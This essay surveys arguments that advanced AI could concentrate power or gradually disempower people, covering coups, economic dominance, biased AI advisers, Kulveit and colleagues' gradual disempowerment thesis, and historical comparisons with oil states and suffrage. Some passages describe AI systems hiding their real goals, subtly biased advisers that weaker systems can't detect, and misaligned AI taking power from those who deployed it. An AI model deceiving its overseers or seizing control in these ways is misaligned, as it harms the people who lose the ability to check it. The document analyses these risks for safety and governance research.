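80,000 Hours thinks a small group could come to make all the important decisions through a coup or in other ways. Hadshar's profile of the problem for the organisation describes three routes: power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference. Epistemic interference means damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interests.

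One economic route to power is for a company or country to grow so much faster than everyone else that it comes to own nearly everything. Suppose a company starts with 1% of world output and doubles its production every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. After fourteen years it would produce 99% of world output. But it would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI throughout, and governments would have all that time to tax it, break it up or copy it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges many such complications and calls all its economic scenarios quite speculative. In another of these scenarios, the leader in AI might be first to claim resources in space, and might then be able to defend them indefinitely.

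Epistemic interference can be accidental or deliberate. Events may move too fast for people to follow, or AI advisers may favour the companies that built them because of careless training. Companies and officials could also hide what they are doing, or use AI to lobby every member of a legislature individually. When Hadshar discussed this with 80,000 Hours, her interviewer doubted that the public would trust an AI's account of its own developer. Hadshar replied that journalists and courts may matter more as checks than the public, and that they may need AI just to keep up with the volume of information. She also conceded that people might stop using AI advice if it became bad enough, and that AI could instead make people better informed.

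The profile's main example is an invented company, Apex AI. By 2029 its AI can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the country's computing power for AI, but he drops the idea when the council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause a collapse. The models run on Apex's technology and are subtly biased towards the company, and less advanced systems can't detect the bias. By 2035 the executives could seize control of the council, but they don't need to, because it already does what they want.

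Each route makes the others easier in this story. Tax revenue makes the government reluctant to confront Apex. That reluctance gives the company a place in government, where it can shape the information officials would have to act on. The story also depends on a remarkable lack of suspicion. Nobody hires a rival to check the forecasts, and no court, newspaper or opposition party manages to make an issue of a merger that the president opposed. Hadshar gives more weight to money and information than Davidson does, though both think all three routes matter.

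### What might prevent it

Power can become concentrated without most people losing it permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment needs to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Sceptics can point to several such ways.

Forethought's exploratory note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a private company the least likely kind of AI project to end up ruling the world, because a government starts with far more military power, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force. This is convincing if officials have a year or two to notice what is happening, but if AI capability doubles every month, they may act too late. Even a successful intervention would leave the same AI under the control of a president or prime minister. A commenter on Cotra's post thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely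 than rule by a company, and finds that concerning too. Other countries could still restrain the government by threatening war or withholding components it needs to make chips, but they would also need time.

One objection is that rivals may stay close to the leader. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons: automated research may speed up progress only a little, any intelligence explosion may soon end, and skills such as persuasion may have a low upper limit. This objection fails if progress turns out to be very fast. Close competition also does little to restrain a head of state. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a president could buy military AI from several equally good companies and have all of it made personally loyal to him, unless the companies agreed to refuse. A company, by contrast, would need a very large intelligence explosion to build a robot army in secret.

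Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies, though elected leaders have sometimes dismantled democracy from within. This record is good evidence about human soldiers, but it would be a poor guide to an automated army, however slowly the army was automated. Hadshar's interviewer objected that armed forces take a long time to adopt new technology. Hadshar replied that this made her more worried, because an army with little practice at vetting AI might then rush to adopt it under pressure from a rival. She noted that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years.

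Nearly everyone, including most powerful people, would lose from a dictatorship. Hadshar expects fierce resistance if people can see clearly what is happening, but she doubts that they will see it. A war or mass unemployment may distract them, and it may be hard to distinguish ordinary collusion among the rich from a permanent loss of power. The returns to capital might also be so large that the leading group could buy off anyone in a position to oppose it. The objection that people would resist is strong if the change takes decades, because they would have many chances to notice and organise, but weak if the decisive period lasts a few months.

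One objection is that a plotter who suspects his AI is misaligned may not dare to use it, since it could turn on him. Fast progress doesn't answer this objection and may strengthen it, because he would have less time to test the AI. But the objection no longer applies if alignment succeeds, so it shouldn't reassure anyone worried about a world in which AI reliably follows orders. It can also fail when the AI is misaligned, because the AI might hide its real goals and the plotter might wrongly trust it. Forethought thinks his coup might then succeed until the AI took power from him.

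### Safeguards

Forethought's report proposes that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that companies adopt security that works even against their own senior executives. Under its proposals, no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armed forces would buy military AI from several independent suppliers. More tentatively, the report suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that a ruler would still depend on human soldiers to suppress a revolt.

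An AI that follows the law still needs some way to decide what the law requires. If every military AI deferred completely to a supreme court, the judges could seize power. Today, soldiers would probably ignore a court that claimed the powers of the president and the legislature. If the AIs relied only on the text of the law, someone could exploit a loophole its drafters missed. Forethought has no complete solution, and recommends a very large effort to test the rules and the AIs on difficult cases, including absurd ones.

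A determined leader might also remove the safeguards before seizing power. Forethought replies that a leader couldn't remove all of them alone, since some would be terms in contracts with AI companies, and that many people would try to seize power only if they saw an easy opportunity. Powerful people who don't know which of them will end up in control also have a reason to agree on limits now. 80,000 Hours is less sure that work to prevent power grabs is safe. Tighter government control of companies could help officials seize power, and public warnings could give ambitious people ideas or start a race to seize power first. It therefore advises most people to keep the problem in mind without working on it directly.

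The most obvious protection against a dominant company is to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra sees a conflict between this and preventing AI takeover. Companies in close competition have less time for safety work. A company with a year's lead could spend six months checking whether its new system is safe and still be ahead, while one level with three rivals would fall behind if it stopped for a month. Equal competition would also be hard to arrange. Some people favour a single central project for the sake of safety, but Forethought advises against one unless other risks make it necessary. The trade-off between limiting companies' power and preventing AI takeover doesn't apply to every safeguard. For example, auditing an AI for hidden goals is useful whether a person put them there or they arose by accident.

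A project run jointly by several democracies might avoid both a race among its members and control by one leader. In its note on world government, Forethought sees advantages in such a coalition, with voting shares fixed in advance and an agreement to renegotiate after some years. It reasons that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies representation by a hundred million, while including the whole world would multiply it by only about another ten. Excluded countries might object, and Forethought warns that they could steal the AI or attack the project. It recommends offering them large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty.

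Cotra is currently interested in two measures that don't require equal competitors. One would make AI companies sell any model they use internally. The other would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to prevent anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing this. Compulsory sales would end exclusive access to the best models, but a customer who could afford a thousand copies would still be much less powerful than an owner running millions. Compulsory sales would also put dangerous abilities on the market. Forethought would rather confine military capabilities to several government bodies and give hacking capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems.

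A third party would have to verify compliance with both of Cotra's measures. This is feasible while companies have similarly capable AI, because an inspector can use one company's AI to examine another's. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if one company had a massive lead, its own systems might be the only ones capable of vetting its products, and nobody could rely on the results.

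## The argument that people could lose influence without anyone seizing it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without anyone staging a coup. In this account, companies, ministries and private individuals hand work to AI for ordinary reasons, such as lower cost or better service. Each decision slightly reduces the influence people had because others needed them. This could happen even if the AI systems never plot and do exactly what each employer asks.

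The paper starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also serve people because they depend on human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI removed it, strikes, boycotts and votes would also become less effective.

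### A loan officer, her neighbours and the finance ministry

Imagine a loan officer called Ana, in a country whose law requires a person to review every refused loan. Her bank buys an AI that assesses applications for a few cents each and makes fewer mistakes than she does. Ana still spends half an hour reviewing each refusal properly. A rival bank obeys the letter of the law by paying one employee to click "confirm" on hundreds of refusals an hour, so it can offer cheaper loans. Ana's bank does the same and dismisses her.

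The bank also stops training new loan officers. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers and students to stop investing in any skill they think AI will soon have, which makes the change harder to reverse. They add that employing a person means paying payroll taxes and a minimum wage and following safety rules, while few such costs apply to AI. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. The economy is therefore mostly people making things for other people. Ana has lost her salary, and with it most of her influence as a customer.

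She and her former colleagues campaign for proper human review. Most of their neighbours hear about the campaign through AI assistants and AI-written news. Many borrowers prefer the bank's patient AI adviser to the people who used to turn them down. They see the campaigners as former employees defending their old jobs.

The paper treats culture as a population of ideas and habits that compete to spread. Until now, they have all needed people to spread them. Harmful ideas have often spread widely, but an idea that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community. If AI systems write, select and pass on ideas, this limit no longer applies, and new variants may appear faster than people can learn to resist them. The paper's early example is Sydney, the volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers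 wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

The government now collects little tax from Ana and a great deal from the automated banks. The finance ministry uses AI to draft its rules, because a foreign financial centre that uses AI can revise its rules in an afternoon. The ministry's AI correctly advises that abolishing human review would attract investment, and parliament abolishes it. Nobody has lied or broken the law, and every AI has done what its operator wanted, but people like Ana have less influence over the banks, the news and the ministry than before.

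Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to replace many of the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and to help governments predict and prevent protests. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them, and what existing laws mean.

Ana may still live comfortably. The paper calls this *relative* disempowerment, in which people get richer while their share of decisions shrinks. It compares their position with that of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and culture are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but who have little influence over the states around them. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't get necessities, which the paper says could end in extinction. This outcome needs more explanation than the loss of influence. Either the machines'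 earnings belong to human owners and somebody decides to let everyone else starve, or the owners have somehow lost those earnings.

### When one institution tries to rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread through the same connections that might let a healthy part of society correct a failing one. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both law and public attitudes.

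They also argue that solving the problem in one area can move it to another. If the government taxes the banks and pays Ana an income, she relies on a state that no longer depends on her. If it regulates AI-made media to protect her judgement, it gains power over what she hears. More direct democracy would give her more say over the government, but it would also expose the government more to whatever was shaping voters' opinions.

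Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, offers a partial answer in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. The state could give everybody capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. This is better than an annual handout because people's incomes wouldn't depend on a new decision to redistribute every year, but they would still need the state to enforce their ownership. One participant in the discussion of his notes pointed out that a person who loses her savings today can earn a wage, which wouldn't be possible for someone who had only her savings.

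### The cost of keeping people in charge

The argument depends on competition. An owner who valued human judgement might keep Ana if the bank could afford to. Kulveit and colleagues claim that those who resist replacing people will eventually lose their place to those who don't, and they apply this to states as well as firms. They quote a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues on competition between states, which concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". If a country limited automation to protect its citizens, the most powerful countries might still be those whose citizens had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect legal limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. They propose measuring people's loss of influence, taxing AI revenues, and developing AI delegates that could argue for people's interests at machine speed, but they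 say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping that loss.

This idea was familiar to rationalists long before the paper. Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" describes competitions in which each participant can get ahead by sacrificing something they all value. Those who make the sacrifice displace those who refuse, and in the end everyone has lost what they valued and nobody is ahead. One of his later essays, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, imagines groups of automated corporations that form self-sufficient sectors of the economy.

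Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) adds a mechanism specific to machine learning, in which training makes AI very good at improving what people can measure, such as reported crime or quarterly profit, and civilisation slowly drifts away from what they care about but can't measure. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an EA Forum post, traces this line of thought back to Christiano's description of "going out with a whimper". However, his story is about misaligned AI, so it only partly supports the expectation that aligned AI will leave most people without power.

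Andrew Critch's 2021 post "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" focuses more on companies than on the goals of any single AI. In a later version by Critch and Stuart Russell, which Kulveit and colleagues say matches their own scenario, companies automate their internal work to operate faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because human partners slow them down. Eventually the companies supply one another in a closed loop that Critch and Russell call a production web. The companies have no human workers or customers to look after, and people never agree on when to stop the production web.

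In an online discussion, a defender of the 2025 paper reduced its premise to a simple model. Two teams, each made up of people and AIs, compete, and only the stronger one survives the week. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks its AI for the same thing, on the condition that the team's human members stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would survive but that its human members would no longer be in charge.

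Whether this follows depends on how much the condition costs. Suppose that two companies are identical except that one has kept people in charge, and that its rival therefore grows faster by a factor of 1 + *d* each year. The company's size relative to its rival halves after

T = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *d*) years.

If people must approve every decision, *d* might be 20%, and the company shrinks to half its rival's size in less than four years. If the owners check the results only once a year and keep the right to change the AI's instructions, *d* might be 0.01%, and the same decline takes almost 7,000 years. These numbers are invented, but they show that competition is a good reason to expect people to leave the daily work and a much weaker reason to expect owners to give up the profits or the final say. A critic of the paper argued similarly in the same discussion that it is fine to let AI make the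 decisions and that what matters is who gets to spend the proceeds.

Keeping people formally in charge may not give them much control, though. An employee who confirms hundreds of refusals an hour is formally in charge of them, but she would probably miss a bad one. The LessWrong post *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and treats both as matters of degree. A government that let AI automate AI research and join the armed forces, when the evidence couldn't rule out that the AI was scheming, would have handed over trust even if people still made the decisions. A commenter on the post doubts that the two stay separate, because a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI's briefings and analyses may in effect have handed them over. Another commenter, under *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, argues that people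 learn to judge difficult work by doing it, so if they only review what AI produces, they gradually lose the ability to review it and may not notice.

### Whose wishes an aligned AI would serve

Davidson accepts much of this but doubts its conclusion. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he asks how the people controlling AI would lose power if it does what they want. Wages may vanish, but the income would then go to capital, which people own. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it heavily. AI might produce most culture, but human customers would still choose what to consume, and people harmed by what they chose would visibly lose status to those who chose better.

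Davidson finds the political version especially hard to imagine. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If alignment were solved, each of them could have a truthful superintelligent adviser that warned of approaching disaster, and the group would be small enough to negotiate. He sees no reason why Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost control. He grants that there are coherent scenarios in which every human loses power despite successful alignment, but guesses that they are about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He spent a couple of days on his notes and didn't derive the figure from anything, so it is best read as a ranking.

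He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. During the years it would take for people to lose influence, millions of AI systems would be working on alignment. They would either make progress and improve one another's alignment, or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the main danger would be an AI takeover.

Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied under Davidson's notes that the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. He agrees that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment if the word means aligned with humanity as a whole, but he thinks it can happen even with aligned AI if the word means something close to intent alignment. He expects a ministry's AI to serve the ministry and a company's AI to serve the company, and he thinks the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it.

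Ana's bank shows how this could work. The chief executive dislikes what automation is doing to the town, but the board will replace her if profits fall. The board answers to pension funds, which have instructed their AI managers to seek the highest return. The pensioners never asked for the bank to dismiss its loan officers, and nobody consults them. The people in this chain get an outcome none of them would have chosen, even though every AI follows its instructions.

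Kulveit compares this loss of influence to that of the British crown. Medieval kings had a real say in what the taxes were and how to spend them. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in either. Another commenter objected that British kings hadn't lost their power so smoothly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. This weakens the comparison, because it makes the crown's decline look more like a series of takeovers than a drift. A further comment under Davidson's notes partly supports the comparison. Aristocrats read commoners such as Voltaire because they were the wittiest writers available, and some of those aristocrats sincerely came to believe that they should have less power. AI writers might persuade people in the same way, though the commenter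 expected people who favour human control to be able to pay for equally entertaining AI.

Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice what was happening and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit had described two options for the American government's AI systems. They could serve the government as an institution, and people would end up rubber-stamping the results. Or they could serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and both citizens and the rest of the state would resist. This leaves out a third option, an AI that serves a constitution under which elections decide who gives the orders. It would hold the election and obey the winner. That would preserve the voters' formal power, though they would need some way to understand what they were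 voting on.

One critic argued that ordinary selfishness would prevent a complete loss of human control. Shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their power. Before approving a new structure for their organisation, they could ask an honest AI whether they would lose power under it, and they would vote it down if the answer was yes. They wouldn't need to cooperate with anybody outside the organisation. Kulveit replied that leaders already serve their institutions in exchange for money and status. One of the paper's defenders imagined people knowingly choosing to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI could do as it pleased.

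Some people would surely accept that offer. But for every human to lose power, nearly everyone with a large fortune or high office would have to accept it, or the few who refused would have to lose what they held. The critics' case is stronger here, as long as the AI is honest with its owners. In his notes, Davidson himself tried to construct a case in which it isn't. People might prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, companies might stop selling the truthful kind, and people might hear warnings from the remaining truth-seekers as attacks. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought that AI would have to be truthful wherever people could check it, and that employees of the AI companies would want truthful systems for themselves.

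The critics' argument gives little reassurance to anyone who isn't a large shareholder or a senior official. Davidson finds the paper much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while a small elite kept it, and he notes that the elite wouldn't need to seize power. His tenfold estimate therefore isn't evidence against the expectation that aligned AI will leave most people without power. He and Kulveit disagree about whether the last few dozen people with power would lose it too.

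They also disagree about urgency. Davidson thinks a gradual process would give people time to understand it and use powerful AI against it, so he would leave most of the work until later. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that public reasoning is already declining and that institutions are already unable to fix such problems. The urgency may differ between groups. An elite that kept its power could respond late, but people like Ana would have the most leverage early on, while their employers still needed them.

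### Whether people should mind

Beren Millidge, who argued that owning capital won't protect humanity, has also argued that losing power might make little difference to most people. A typical person already has no effect on the economy, because somebody equally qualified would take her job if she left. Her vote almost never decides an election. She doesn't choose which technologies companies develop, and software she doesn't understand selects much of what she watches. Yet most people are reasonably happy, since they care more about their families, work and hobbies than about directing history. Millidge asks why it should matter to them whether the distant officials and engineers who make these decisions are human.

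He also thinks people might live very well on a tiny share of what an AI civilisation produced. By his estimate, the observable universe contains at least 200 billion galaxies, so a billionth of them would be 200 galaxies, which could support trillions of people. He warns that fierce competition among AI systems could eliminate even this share, and that a single dominant AI with no concern for people would leave them nothing.

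Millidge's description of individual life is accurate, but it leaves out the power people have as a group. Ana's employer could replace her, but it couldn't do without loan officers. Her vote won't decide an election, but a government that let millions of people like her go hungry would probably lose one. This collective power protects her even though she never uses it. Millidge does give a good reason to think that people wouldn't *feel* powerless after the change, which might also make them slow to resist it.

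A bolder defence is that wise AI would make better decisions than people do. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and says it could be a grave mistake to withhold control from AI that is truly aligned. He compares human leaders who keep control in such a world to a ten-year-old making big decisions. But intent alignment doesn't make an AI wise, and an AI that reliably serves a selfish owner will pursue selfish ends more competently. Even an AI with excellent judgement could leave people unable to take control back if they later disagreed with it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* accepts that someone might be confident an AI is honest and obedient and still be right to hesitate before putting it in charge.

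By autumn 2026, people who build AI were arguing about this publicly. Critics called the idea of deliberately letting AI systems run the world "handoverism", and Dean Ball described it as a silent consensus. The alignment researcher Jan Leike rejected both the description and the idea. Axios then reported that executives at rival companies were attacking the view, which they attributed to people inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI.

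Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, denied holding any such view. He said that advocates of autocracy had always promised faster and better decisions than democracy, and that people shouldn't give up self-government for efficiency, whether the ruler was a person or an AI. But he thought it was often desirable to let AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted limits on AI that builds its own successors.

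Amodei's distinction is reasonable for any single task, but gradual disempowerment happens through many such tasks. Ana's bank automated loan reviews, the newspapers automated their articles, and the ministry automated its drafting, but none of them chose to surrender control of the country to AI. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon remarked during the dispute that opposing a handover in principle is easy, but that organisations keep finding that they do better by giving more of themselves to AI. This can continue even if nobody believes in handoverism. Opponents of a handover therefore need to say which tasks people should keep even when AI does them better, and who will bear the resulting losses.

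### The missing opposition

A sociologist might doubt that Ana's campaign would fail so easily. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička criticises the paper and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse, take today's attitudes for granted, and leave out social mechanisms, the recurring processes by which people interpret a technology, organise around it and change its course.

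Jedlička expects some people to become attached to AI and others to react against it, with movements forming on both sides and countries adopting the technology at different speeds. Beliefs about AI could also change events whether or not they were true, just as a bank can fail because customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people may decline to go through. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI itself arrives.

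A LessWrong reader had made a plainer version of this complaint about the original paper. The reader asked for one simple story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible and AI systems ended up in control instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. The story would have to explain how the shareholders lost their money and why no politician won an election by promising to stop a process that was leaving everyone hungry.

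The paper does describe some mechanisms, such as competition between firms and a state's dependence on taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss attempts by one part of society to correct another, though mainly to explain how they could backfire. But Jedlička is right that organised opposition plays very little part in the paper's account, and this matters for its claim that the loss of influence would be permanent. A bank workers' union could strike while the bank still needed its members, and a government elected with their votes could require human review at every bank that lends in the country, including foreign ones. The rival bank would then lose the advantage it had from cheaper loans.

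Opposition can also come too late or make matters worse. Workers who formed a union only after losing their jobs could not strike. Jedlička's own example of how society and technology shape each other is the history of modern weapons, in which governments that feared one another paid scientists to build more destructive ones. Conflict over AI could slow automation in some countries and speed it up in others, particularly those that expected a war.

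## Historical comparisons: oil states, voting rights and coups

The argument from the end of human labour rests on the premise that rulers share power only with people they need. Being needed has not been enough alone, because labour brought bargaining power only where people could withhold it. Farming empires depended on peasants for thousands of years without giving them a vote. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century and made the survivors' labour scarce. English peasants later won higher wages and escaped serfdom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually tied their peasants more tightly to the land.

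The relevant case for AI is the reverse, in which people who already have rights stop being useful. No society has gone through this completely, but some governments have done without their citizens' taxes, others have stopped needing mass armies, and rich countries have millions of voters who do no paid work.

### Oil and democracy

A rentier state lives on income from a resource such as oil, so it needs little tax from its citizens' work. An oil field also employs few people, which makes it a fair stand-in for a data centre. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He tested whether a country's oil exports, as a share of GDP, helped predict its democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, five years later. He controlled for average income, the country's earlier score, the Muslim share of its population, membership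 of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), and worldwide changes from year to year.

Ross estimated that a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost 1.5 points because of it. The effect was largest in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 finds an oil field that yields $10 billion of exports a year, his model predicts a fall of 0.93 points over five years. If the average income is $8,000, the predicted fall is only 0.16. Other minerals had a similar effect to oil, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. This fits the argument from labour well, because farming employs many more people for the same value of exports.

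The evidence on taxes fits it less well. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes tended to become more democratic, and adding these taxes to the model shrank the effect of oil by 17%. But the link faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead, so people apparently respond to a tax rise at once or not at all. He also quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist who found that the region had tax revolts but saw little sign of taxpayers demanding democracy. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, though Ross found no evidence that they had more soldiers.

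Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the whole finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries differ in ways that no dataset records, such as how capable the state was before anyone drilled. A weak state might depend on oil because it failed to develop other industries, and might also fail to become democratic, without oil being the cause. Haber and Menaldo therefore assembled data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself at different times. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher. Nineteen showed the opposite, and the rest had no clear pattern. Ross's results are open to this objection, since he reports in a footnote that oil lost statistical significance in a similar test.

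Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the relationship between oil and democracy changed around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Haber and Menaldo had also drawn conclusions about oil states without comparing them to a control group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other states democratised further and faster.

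Andersen and Ross make the stronger case for recent decades, though the effect they find is modest. They estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984. *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, which pools the results of earlier studies, also finds a negative link between oil and democracy, though the link varies considerably between regions. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, are more sceptical. They point out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic through their resource booms, and attribute the apparent worldwide curse to events specific to the Middle East and North Africa.

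Andersen and Ross cite other studies finding that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. This difference matters for predictions about AI, because the findings are decent evidence that a ruler who doesn't need taxpayers can resist their demands, but much weaker evidence that voters lose their vote when the government stops needing their taxes.

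### Norway and Qatar

Writers on AI sometimes exaggerate how badly oil states treat their people. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on the use of AI models, partly because they fear that governments funded by AI would neglect their citizens as oil states do. They claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is a poor description of the Gulf monarchies, where citizens are often comfortable but have very little say in government.

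Qatar is an extreme example. Its citizens pay no income tax, and the state provides free schooling, health care and, for many of them, a job. The emir chooses the government. In 2021 citizens elected two-thirds of an advisory council for the first time, but in 2024 the emir called a referendum in which they approved a return to appointing all of it. Norway also exports a lot of oil and gas, and saves much of the income in a public fund. But its voters elect the parliament that decides how much of the fund to spend, and they have repeatedly replaced governments since oil production began.

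Norway and Qatar found oil at very different points in their political history. Norway adopted a constitution in 1814 and gave the vote to all men in 1898 and to women in 1913. When drillers struck a large oil field in 1969, the country already had parties, courts, trade unions and a tax office, and voters could punish any politician who tried to keep the money. In Qatar, the main check on the ruler before oil was a small class of merchants whose money he needed. Ross cites research by Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the governments of Qatar and Kuwait less accountable to merchants. Qatar had no elected body that could claim the new revenue in their place.

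This order of events is encouraging for today's democracies, since labour-replacing AI would reach them after their institutions were well established. But Venezuela was also a democracy for decades while it lived on oil, and it ceased to be one under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. Norway also never depended on oil as heavily. By Ross's measure, its fuel exports were worth about 13% of GDP in the mid-1990s, compared with 34% in Qatar. Most Norwegians still work and pay substantial taxes, so their government has never had to decide how to treat a population it didn't need.

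Qatar also complicates the argument from labour. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of its residents and do most of the work. The state could not run without them, yet they have less power than the citizens, because employers can replace any one of them and the government can send them home. The citizens live well although few industries need them. The ruling family still wants their loyalty and relies on people to guard its palaces. We can't tell from the Gulf's history whether the family would stay as generous if its guards were always loyal.

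### Why elites extended the vote

European elites gave up their monopoly on voting during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, often without losing a war or a revolution. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed an explanation in 2000. Poor people can sometimes threaten a revolution, for instance during a slump, but the threat is temporary. The rich can promise them money, but everybody knows the payments may stop once the danger is over. Giving them the vote is a more credible promise because voters can still set taxes after the threat has passed.

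Suppose that a revolution would be worth £10 a year to each worker, after allowing for the damage, and that the rich can afford to pay each worker at most £25 in any year. They pay only in years when a revolution is possible. If one is possible every second year, workers can expect an average of £12.50 a year and have no reason to revolt. If one is possible only every fifth year, they can expect just £5, so they will revolt while they have the chance unless they get something lasting, such as the vote. The rich can therefore prevent a revolution with welfare alone when the threat is frequent, but have to extend the vote when it is rare. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, which had a well-organised socialist movement, built a welfare state before its parliament controlled the government.

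Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried Britain's 1832 Reform Act, openly said that he wanted to prevent a revolution. The threat of revolution explains other extensions of the vote less well. Britain's 1867 act roughly doubled the electorate, and historians largely credit competition between the parties, since the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli wanted to outdo the Liberals. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893, although no one feared that they would revolt.

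In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, ordinary people's power comes from their ability to win a revolt. If machines could put down any uprising, workers would gain nothing from revolting, and an elite that had not yet shared power would have no reason to do so. People who already vote are in a better position because the elite would have to take the vote back, but obedient machines would make that easier too. Workers who can still strike but expect to lose that ability are like the poor in a revolutionary year. Their power is temporary, so a promise of future income won't stay credible for long. The model implies that they should ask for lasting power instead, such as a legal say in whose orders the machines follow.

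If party competition was what extended the vote, the prediction is less bleak. Politicians would still have a reason to court people who did no work, as long as elections still decided who governed.

### Votes for soldiers

Other researchers connect political rights to mass armies. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that societies become more equal when a larger share of the population has to fight. Swedish suffrage campaigners used the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote", and Sweden extended the vote to nearly all men within a decade of introducing general conscription. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to all adult men and most women over thirty, but barred conscientious objectors from voting for five years.

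A mass army didn't always bring political equality. Prussia conscripted its men throughout the nineteenth century, but until 1918 it weighted their votes by the taxes they paid. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a broader claim to 80,000 Hours, that democracy came from competitive pressure between nations rather than moral enlightenment. On this view, a country that armed itself with machines would gain nothing in war by keeping its people content.

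The end of conscription is a partial test of whether voting rights depend on a government's need for soldiers. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and France's last conscripts went home in 2001. Neither country took the vote away from young men, and hardly anyone suggested it. This suggests that a right can outlast the military need that helped create it, at least for a few decades. But both governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and their volunteer soldiers could still refuse an order.

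### Voters nobody employs

Pensioners, people with severe disabilities and the long-term unemployed can vote, and governments pay many of them an income. The usual reply to this counterexample is that workers protect these groups, partly because every worker expects to grow old.

British policy suggests that people's usefulness to the economy only partly determines how much money the government gives them. Between 2016 and 2020, the government froze most benefits for people of working age, including many with low-paid jobs, but raised the state pension every year under a rule that guaranteed an increase of at least 2.5%. If economic usefulness alone decided who got money, low-paid workers should have done better than the retired. Pensioners vote more reliably than the young, and politicians of every party wanted their support.

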